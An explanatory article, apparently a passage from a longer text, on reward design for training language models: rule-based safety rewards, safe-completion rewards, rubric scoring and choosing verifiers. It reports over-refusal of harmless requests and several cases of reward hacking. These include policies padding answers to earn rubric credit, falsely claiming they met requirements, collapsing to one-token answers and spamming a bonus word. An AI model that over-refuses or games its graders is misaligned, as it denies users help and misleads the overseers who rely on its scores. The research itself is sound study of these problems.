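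Mu and colleagues fitted the weights automatically. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four answers of known quality. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with disallowed content. The rules already determine the right order, so nobody had to rank the answers. For each pair, the fitting procedure minimises

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x, y_{\text{worse}}) - R_{\text{tot}}(x, y_{\text{better}})\right)$$

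This loss is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one, as it does for every pair in the table. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of response would have been enough.

The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, marking the propositions as true or false for each, and used these labels to refine the grader's prompts. Accuracy on this set rose with the size of the grader, from 44% for the smallest model to 68%, 75% and 94% for the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4. Policies trained with smaller graders refused harmless requests more often.

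### Safety and over-refusal

Mu and colleagues compared three models. The first used only the helpfulness data. The second added human preference labels for the safety prompts, from annotators with months of experience with similar policies. The third used the rules. Researchers on the team then labelled the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Policy | No disallowed content | No over-refusal | F1 |
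|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, $2ab/(a+b)$, which is low if either is low. The human labels produced the safest policy, but it refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. The rules reduced this to 3%, but the resulting policy produced some disallowed content.

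Whether that makes the rules better depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal, and the F1 counts them equally. The helpfulness-only policy shows why equal weighting is questionable. It has a higher F1 than the policy with human safety labels and is within about one standard error of the rules' result. Yet on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, between 14% and 31% of its answers contained disallowed content, depending on the automated grader, compared with 4 to 5% with the rules and about 1% or less with human labels. A developer worried about rare but serious harm could reasonably choose the human-labelled policy.

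XSTest is a public test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The policy trained with rules avoided over-refusal on 99.5% of its prompts, compared with 95.5% for the policy trained on human labels. In a smaller policy, adding the rules to an over-cautious reward model trained on human safety labels cut over-refusals by about 16 percentage points.

### How the human labels went wrong

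In one experiment, annotators ranked replies to people who had mentioned self-harm. The instructions didn't cover hotlines for different countries, and some annotators favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. With rule-based rewards, developers can fix this by adding a proposition and refitting the weights.

A second failure came from the choice of examples, though the individual labels may have been correct. The first policy trained on the human safety data refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the data included a refusal marked as bad, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to cause the over-refusal. Mu and colleagues added bad refusals by hand before training the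 human-labelled policy in the table, so the comparison doesn't depend on this mistake.

### What the method needs

The rules can only be as good as the policies behind them. Mu and colleagues assume that the people responsible have already agreed on which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond, and their paper doesn't cover how to reach that agreement. A company that is still arguing about whether its model should answer questions about lock-picking can't settle the matter by making the reward more precise.

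The method also has to put each prompt in the right category, because the same refusal is ideal for one category and unacceptable for another. A model assigned the categories, and people agreed with 85% of its "comply" labels and 90% of its "hard refusal" labels. Where people disagreed with the label, the rules may have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

The grader has to be capable as well. The smallest model judged yes-or-no statements with 44% accuracy, which is worse than a coin toss. Finally, many good qualities don't break down into obvious statements. Mu and colleagues give essay writing as an example, and suggest using rules for specific demands, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for overall coherence. Rubrics written for individual prompts, the subject of the next section, are an attempt to go further.

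### How OpenAI's safety training has changed

OpenAI next trained the model itself to reason about the rules. In deliberative alignment, the method used for the reasoning models o1 and o3, a model first answers prompts that include the relevant rules. Developers then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on its own reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning.

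These models still had to choose between complying and refusing, and the choice depended on how the request sounded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a user asking for the electrical specifications to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when the user asked for the same information in slightly different words.

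For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore began to reward the safety of the answer instead of the correct decision to comply or refuse. The policy can answer fully, give general information without operational detail, or decline and suggest alternatives. One reward model scores the answer's safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Dangerous instructions with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$ get a reward of 0, whereas in the sum that Mu and colleagues used, high helpfulness could make up for low safety. A bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.1, while a safe overview with $h = 0.6$ gets 0.6, so the short apology that was the ideal hard refusal in 2024 became one of the least rewarded safe answers. The test in the written policy also changed, from whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing to whether an answer would make harm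 materially easier.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two otherwise similar models. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. The automated evaluation also showed a large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts, but this is weaker evidence because its scoring was close to what the training had rewarded. It gave a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one.

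The remaining failures seemed to be milder. Among unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, a grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

OpenAI has kept this approach in 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completions as its main safety measure. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, refuses fewer harmless ones, and adds fewer judgmental caveats. The card says that the model learns to reason about OpenAI's policies during training, but it doesn't describe the reward, so the improvement can't be credited to any particular reward formula.

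Refusals are still useful where the stakes are high. OpenAI said before the release that it had trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model also learned to apply a stricter refusal boundary for users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. The right answer to a borderline question can now depend on who is asking, which the 2024 content policy did not cover.

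## Scoring open-ended answers with rubrics

Developers can apply a rule such as "the response contains a short apology" to every refusal, but a good answer to a medical question needs facts specific to that question. A rubric lists rules for grading responses to a single prompt, usually called criteria, and gives each one a weight. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats rubrics and constitutions as the same kind of object. A constitution sets out criteria before anyone has seen the prompt, and a rubric adapts those criteria to the prompt.

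### Writing the criteria

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts write rubrics for Surge AI, a company that sells training data. The expert first reads several models' answers and restates what the user wants and why. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. Criteria that took the request literally would reward vocabulary lists for beginners. The expert then writes 10 to 40 criteria, each covering the smallest point that still makes sense on its own. Criteria about facts include the correct answer, so the judge doesn't have to recall it.

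The expert also tests each criterion on the judge. They grade a reference answer by hand and check that the judge gives the same verdict, then edit the answer so that the correct verdict flips and check that the judge's verdict flips too. A criterion that a poem should avoid alliteration failed this test because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. It worked once the expert defined alliteration as the repetition of stressed initial consonants. A second expert reviews the finished rubric.

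Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts of this kind. The share of criteria it met on held-out prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points, and its scores on two outside benchmarks of instruction following rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points.

A model can write rubrics far more cheaply. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model each prompt with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 units but recommends starting with about 150 for safety. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, and 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial.

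The quality of a rubric generated from a reference answer depends on how much that answer contains. In a chemistry example, the reference is one sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The model writing the rubric had to find most of the criteria elsewhere, and one of them gives 4 points for explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. That word comes from the question and is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", so the policy would earn points for explaining something that doesn't exist.

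Gunjal and colleagues compared human-written and model-written rubrics on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained policies on about 3,500 conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. Policies trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Those trained on a model's rubrics scored 35.9% if the model had seen a reference answer and 32.0% if it hadn't. At least in this domain, experts' time may therefore be better spent writing good reference answers than writing criteria.

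### From verdicts to a score

Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The rubric gives 5 points for advising against ibuprofen, 3 for explaining the risk of bleeding and 2 for suggesting paracetamol. It deducts 4 if the answer tells the user to stop taking warfarin. For each criterion $i$, with weight $w_i$, a verifier sets $s_i = 1$ if the answer does what the criterion describes and $s_i = 0$ otherwise.

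Developers use two formulas to turn the verdicts into a score. HealthBench adds up the weights of the true statements, including negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive weights:

$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial tasks, has a version that also gives credit for every penalty the answer avoids, and divides by the total of all weights regardless of sign:

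$$r_2 = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i s_i + \sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|(1-s_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

| Answer | True statements | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advises against ibuprofen, suggests paracetamol | 5, 2 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 11/14 = 0.79 |
| B: explains the risk, suggests paracetamol | 3, 2 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 9/14 = 0.64 |
| C: does all three, but says to stop warfarin | 5, 3, 2, −4 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
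| D: says only "I'm not sure" | none | 0/10 = 0 | 4/14 = 0.29 |

For any one rubric, the second score is a rescaling of the first. Here, $r_2 = (10r_1 + 4)/14$. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, both formulas lead to the same update. The choice matters when developers average scores across prompts, add them to another reward, or cut off negative scores at zero. With a cut-off, an answer that only told the user to stop taking warfarin would get the same score as D.

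Suppose the verifier mistakes B's explanation of the risk for advice against ibuprofen and awards the 5 points. B's score becomes 1 under either formula. If these four answers form a GRPO group, B's adjusted reward rises from 0.19 to 1.17, and A's falls from 0.93 to 0.34 although A itself has not changed. The policy then learns to explain the risk without giving the advice.

### Rubrics compared with a plain score

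Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether a judge's scores make a better reward when the judge has a rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts, sampling 16 answers to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in every run. In the baseline runs, it scored each answer from 1 to 10, with or without a reference answer. In the rubric runs, it either judged each criterion separately, with the results combined into a weighted sum, or used the whole rubric to give one score from 1 to 10.

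The single score based on the rubric worked best. Compared with the unaided score, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26% would count as a 30% gain. A generic rubric used for every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answer. In the experiment on HealthBench's own prompts, policies scored 23.9% with the unaided judge, 31.7% when the judge saw the reference answer and 35.9% with a rubric written from that answer, so the reference alone accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

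GPT-4o-mini both trained the policies and graded them on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have looked better than it was. The multiple-choice results largely avoid this problem, but they show a much smaller gain.

### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), a team that included several of the same researchers, later examined this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three models that had no influence on training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical and 76%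 of science criteria, compared with 92% of both for gpt-oss-120b.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues collected the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the last check. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

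These percentages are shares of new credits, not of the whole reward. They could rise even without reward hacking, because once a policy stops improving, a larger share of its new credits will come from the verifier's random errors. But random errors wouldn't explain why GPT-4o-mini's reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, so using a more capable policy didn't solve the problem.

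The damage also appeared on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The medical policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types:

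- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion is to advise against ibuprofen and recommend asking a pharmacist, and the verifier credits an answer that does only one of these.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The verifier fills in something the answer never says, as with B's missing advice.
- **Loose matches (29%).** The answer mentions stomach upset, and the verifier accepts this as an explanation of the bleeding risk because the topic is similar.

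The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors, but the mix was nearly the same for both.

The panel isn't a perfect standard. When medical and science experts graded a separate set of answers, gpt-oss-120b matched them about as well as the panel's members did. GPT-4o-mini scored only about 4 to 6 points lower, on a measure where the others scored around 80. Some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong verifier may therefore have been correct. The difference between the verifiers is more convincing than either one's exact error rate, although each configuration was trained only once.

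### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Even accurate verdicts can reward bad answers if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

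Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded adding things. Criteria for including some content, disclaimer or format carried 90.2% of the weight, compared with 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

The judges without the rubric still had instructions to score conciseness and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, so their verdict partly reflects that standard. It is sensible for medical advice but might be less suitable for a research summary.

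*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medicine with Qwen3-4B. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. But in writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, so rubric training doesn't make answers worse in every domain. In science, the judges disagreed completely.

### When a cheap verifier is enough

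*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reaches a more encouraging conclusion. The researchers screened 52 candidate verifiers and chose 12 for training. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, but only the 8-billion-parameter size on PRBench. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then graded the trained policies using the rubrics.

Policies with 8 billion parameters scored on average 1 point out of 100 lower when trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight Google model, than when trained with the best verifier in each test. Always choosing the cheapest verifier with at least 80% accuracy lowered scores by about 3 points on average, and by 6.2 points on the mixed set of easy and hard HealthBench tasks. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, which graded more carefully. However, the researchers picked Gemma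 after seeing how well the policies trained with it had scored, and they didn't train any policies with the three reference judges.

Agreement with the reference judges did not fully predict which verifier would train the best policy. On the mixed HealthBench tasks, gpt-oss-20b agreed with them on 84% of criteria and Grok 4.20 on 78%, but the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with gpt-oss-20b scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46. Agreement counts every criterion equally, whereas GRPO depends on whether the weighted errors change the ranking of answers to the same prompt. The test set was also small, with 140 tasks.

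Training with some verifiers lowered the policy's score. With LFM2 24B, whose verdicts were no better than chance, the smallest policy learned to give answers about one token long, and its score fell from 0.29 to 0.03. Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges on 76% of criteria, yet the score of the policy of the same size fell from 0.33 to 0.11. The researchers couldn't explain this drop.

### How far the two studies conflict

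An inexpensive verifier can also be a strong one. gpt-oss-120b, the verifier that Mahmoud and colleagues call strong, cost about one eighteenth as much as Claude Opus 4.6 under the same settings in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. But this doesn't settle the matter, because Gemma 4 26B agreed with its reference judges on about 79% of HealthBench criteria, no better than GPT-4o-mini's 83% on medical criteria. The two figures come from different criteria and answers, so the comparison is rough.

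The length of training probably matters more. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their medical policy on about a million answers (12,519 prompts, five passes, 16 answers each). The HealthBench runs in the other study used about 96,000 answers and ended after about 100 steps, well before step 200, when the weak verifier's policy began to decline. The policies also came from different generations of Qwen, and models that start with different tendencies may learn to exploit different mistakes.

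The criteria also differed. Experts wrote the HealthBench and PRBench rubrics, which include explicit penalties, while Mahmoud and colleagues used model-written rubrics with only positive weights. On HealthBench, criteria about correctness or things to avoid carry 22.5% of the weight, which may weaken the incentive to pad answers but doesn't remove it. In the PRBench runs, the average answer grew from around 2,000 tokens to almost 5,000, close to the limit, and by the end 35% to 96% of answers broke off unfinished.

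Both studies relied on panels of frontier models. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel check individual new credits and also compare answers without the rubric, whereas *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* compared total rubric scores and had no dedicated test for reward hacking. A policy that gave complete but bloated answers could do well by that measure.

The results are quite similar on the one measure they share. The weak verifier's policy finished about 4 points below the strong one's on HealthBench, and the gap would have been less than 3 points if each had stopped at its peak. That loss is within the range *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* considers acceptable. The disagreement is about what such a score fails to measure. A recent inexpensive verifier is a reasonable first choice for a short run, but a good rubric score from a better judge doesn't show that people would prefer the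 answers.

### Dropping unstable criteria

A verifier may give different verdicts on the same answer if asked repeatedly. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, remove criteria for which this noise hides the differences between answers. They sample 16 answers to a prompt and have the verifier judge each one $K = 5$ times on every criterion. They then estimate how much of the variation in the average verdicts comes from real differences between answers:

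$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/K}$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between answers and $\sigma_W^2$ is the noise in repeated verdicts on the same answer. If half of the answers pass a criterion 90% of the time and the other half 10%, $\sigma_B^2$ is 0.16, $\sigma_W^2$ is 0.09 and $\rho$ is 0.90. If the rates are 60% and 40%, $\rho$ is only 0.17. The method keeps a criterion for that prompt only if $\rho$ is likely enough to be at least one half.

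On HealthBench, more than 40% of the criteria were unstable during training. Dropping them raised average scores by 3.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter policy and 3.7 points for a 30-billion-parameter one, compared with averaging five verdicts on every criterion. Training took less than 3% longer than with averaging because the judge calls ran in parallel. But developers who currently call the judge once per criterion would need five times as many calls.

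The method removes only random errors, so a verifier that always accepts a loose match would look perfectly stable. When Yin and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge's sampling, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

### Giving the judge tools

Some criteria, such as word limits, can be checked without judgment. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) built a judge that can run short Python programs to check them. In one example, the answer had to contain the letter p at least 15 times. A program counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other. The judge chose correctly in all six runs, while a judge that only read the answers chose the wrong one every time.

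The reward also keeps style from making up for a broken requirement. Each mandatory rule scores 0 or 1, while all the scores for general quality together add less than 1 point. An answer that meets more mandatory rules therefore always scores higher.

Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards and averaged its results on four benchmarks. GRPO with their reward, which used a judge with tools, raised the average from 53.9 to 57.4. With a judge that compared pairs of answers only by reading them, the average fell to 51.8. After training with that second judge, 56 of the model's 541 answers on an instruction-following benchmark ended with an explicit claim to have met the requirements, compared with one before training. The two judges also differed in how they wrote rubrics and scored answers, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. The tools also don't help with criteria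 such as whether medical advice is sound.

### Changing the sum and adding penalties

In a weighted sum, points for easy criteria can offset a failure on the important one. In the warfarin example, C gives dangerous advice and still beats B. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that this offsetting is the main cause of the reversal in medicine, more than the missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise. It measures coverage (the score on HealthBench's criteria for each case) and appropriateness (the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training). A judge model scored both.

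| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with a shorter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

A group of criteria earns its points only if the answer meets all of them. A failure clause adds a condition that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness, whereas shortening the answers recovered almost nothing. Asking the judge for one score based on the whole rubric did about as well as the full method and doesn't require rewriting the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a single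 score worked better than summing the points for each criterion. In science, however, only the rewritten groups helped much.

Grouping too many criteria together can also give answers of different quality the same reward. If advising against ibuprofen and explaining the risk formed one group, A and B would both get only the 2 points for paracetamol, and the policy couldn't learn that A is better. When the researchers put all the criteria in one group, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers.

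The evidence for penalties alone is weaker. Failure clauses raised appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, with and without pitfall criteria, possibly because a model can't easily predict the mistakes a policy will make. Developers could instead read the policy's answers during training and write penalties for the faults they find.

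None of these changes brought medical appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model missed most of the case-specific criteria, so training did help somewhat, but it also lowered medical appropriateness considerably.

### Knowing when to stop

Since the training reward is a poor guide to when a run should end, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric. The gap is the average difference per token:

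$$\Delta = \overline{\log \pi(y \mid x)} - \overline{\log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})}$$

$\Delta$ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer as though it had seen the rubric. Across the four main runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak verifier, $\Delta$ levelled off or reversed midway through training, while the training reward kept rising to the end.

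This signal can detect a bad verifier but not a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. Stopping early may not help in such cases. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most of the damage from the weighted sum came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9. Developers should therefore compare the policy's answers with the untrained model's from the first checkpoint onwards, using judges that don't see the rubric.

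## Choosing feedback by type of request

Giving each type of request its own kind of feedback seems natural, since a program can grade an algebra answer but not a condolence letter. Training on one type of request also changes how a model answers the others, so if most of the improvement carried over, developers could skip much of the work of matching feedback to requests.

### How much carries over between types

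Comparisons of RLHF with training on automatic checks usually change both the prompts and the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately. In the main experiments, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 prompts, using the same PPO settings each time. Each set consisted of competition mathematics problems, web questions from many fields with known answers, or open-ended chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

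The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with a reference answer, or from a reward model that was trained on preference data and was never given a reference answer. A program verified the answers to the mathematics problems, and a small language model verified the answers to the web questions.

In the table, MATH500 and AIME are sets of competition math problems, and MBPP tests the ability to write short programs. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the tested model's answers to open-ended requests with answers from older GPT-4 models. AlpacaEval's win rate is corrected for answer length.

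| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
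| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training came within 0.6 points of mathematics training on MATH500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Two runs of another configuration differed by 2 points, so this gap could be chance. Training with the verifier scored slightly higher on the harder AIME problems and more clearly higher on code.

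For open-ended requests, both the prompts and the reward mattered. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with mathematics prompts and 12.7 with web questions. Using chat prompts added another 13.4. The gain was probably smaller with mathematics prompts because two solutions to a competition problem differ mainly in whether they are right, so a chat model can learn little else from the reward model.

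The chat-trained model also wrote longer answers, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval against about 440 for the models trained with verifiers. Length doesn't seem to explain its lead, because it still scored 77.0 on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting, compared with 62.8 for the model trained on mathematics with a verifier. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave every model lower scores but still ranked the chat-trained one higher, at 21.9 against 8.9 on AlpacaEval. However, no people rated the answers, and the judges may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model.

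Yin and colleagues also mixed mathematics and chat prompts in equal parts. The policy scored 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval when the reward model scored everything. When the verifier scored the mathematics half instead, the policy's MATH500 score rose to 81.0, its AlpacaEval score fell to 46.5, and its Arena-Hard score hardly changed.

Training in sequence gave the best mathematics results. A policy trained on mathematics with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model reached 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard. The opposite order gave 80.4 and 80.2. Both sequences had twice as much training as the single runs, so comparing them with each other is fairer, and the verifier-first order looks slightly better. But its AlpacaEval score was only 48.8, well below the 61.2 from chat training alone.

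Those AlpacaEval scores can move abruptly. During chat training, the score rose from 45.1 to 61.2 in the last third of the run. Scores also rose with the number of chat prompts, from 34.8 after training on 1,000 to 46.4 after 3,000, but the larger sets meant more training steps too.

### Where the carry-over may fail

Qwen3-4B-Base had only learned to continue text, and a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers ran on until they hit the length limit. That share fell to about 3% after mathematics training, so much of the rise in chat scores from training with the verifier probably came from the model learning to answer and stop. The gains in mathematics were more substantial, since reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20%.

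Results with a different model are less encouraging. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering. They trained it on mathematics scored by a verifier, on chat scored by a reward model, or on both.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 18.8 | 29.7 |
| Then mathematics | 24.7 | 28.5 |
| Then chat | 19.4 | 52.3 |
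| Then equal parts of both | 24.0 | 39.0 |

Chat training barely improved mathematics here, and mathematics training didn't improve chat. The mixed run kept nearly all of the mathematics gain but less than half of the AlpacaEval gain. All runs had 120 steps, so the mixed run included only about half as much chat training as the chat-only run.

One possible explanation is that Qwen's pretraining had given it mathematical ability that almost any reinforcement learning could bring out. Yin and colleagues repeated some of their runs on a small Llama model, but no reward raised its MATH500 score by more than about 4 points, so those runs can't show whether this explanation is right.

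The chat runs needed no reference answers, but they still depended on human labels, because they used a reward model that others had trained on a large set of preferences. Yin and colleagues suggest that this reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning. The chat models were also small, with answers of at most 3,072 tokens in training and no separate reasoning stage. The results make a good case for including chat prompts in any training mix, but they don't show that a developer of a strong reasoning model could do without verifiers.

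There is some evidence that training on open-ended requests doesn't damage reasoning. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on instructions, writing and everyday decisions. Its AIME score rose from 80.7 to 81.3, and its score on difficult science questions fell from 62.8 to 62.1.

### Reasoning before a chat answer

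Models usually learn long reasoning from problems with checkable answers, but planning could also help with tasks like outlining an essay. Bhaskar and colleagues taught models to plan by fine-tuning them on 6,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then ran GRPO on about 7,500 real user requests, with a preference reward model scoring only the final answer. For each reasoning model, they trained a counterpart the same way but without reasoning.

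When both versions started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reasoning version won 58.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons and the non-reasoning version won 45.6%. On WildBench, which scores answers to real users' requests from −100 to 100, the reasoning version scored 50.4 and the non-reasoning version 42.0. Reasoning learned from mathematics was much less useful. A public Llama model of the same size that had learned to reason on mathematics scored −10.2 on WildBench, although it also differed in other ways.

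In a blind test on 50 prompts, people preferred a reasoning model's answer to its counterpart's 62% of the time. The margin of error is about 13 points, so this only weakly supports the model judges' verdicts.

Reasoning models may also learn to exploit flaws in a reward sooner than models that don't reason. In one experiment, Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer contained the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, the word appeared in 96% of the reasoning model's answers and 19% of the non-reasoning model's. By step 100, both models used it in about 95% of answers. In ordinary training, the reasoning model added more self-praise and more closing offers to continue the conversation, but fewer bullet points. Developers who add reasoning to a chat model should therefore read samples early in the run.

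### Mathematics and code

An automatic check is the first thing to try when a request has a known answer or a thorough set of tests. It takes few resources to run, and the evidence for using it on these requests is stronger than the evidence for any kind of feedback on other types of request. It fails mainly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form and accepting programs with bugs that the tests don't cover.

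Checking the final answer reveals little about the quality of the explanation. A student who asks why a proof works needs steps they can follow, and a developer who asks for a bug fix may want to know what went wrong. For such requests, a program can check the result, and then a judge with a reference solution can assess the explanation.

### Exact instructions

A program can easily check whether an answer follows an instruction like "Answer in three sentences without commas", but preference reward models often handle such instructions badly. IFEval tests them with 541 prompts. After fine-tuning, the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72.3 on IFEval. Chat training with a preference reward model lowered that score to 57.1, while scores on open-ended chat rose sharply. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which can't reliably tell whether an answer has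 followed such an instruction.

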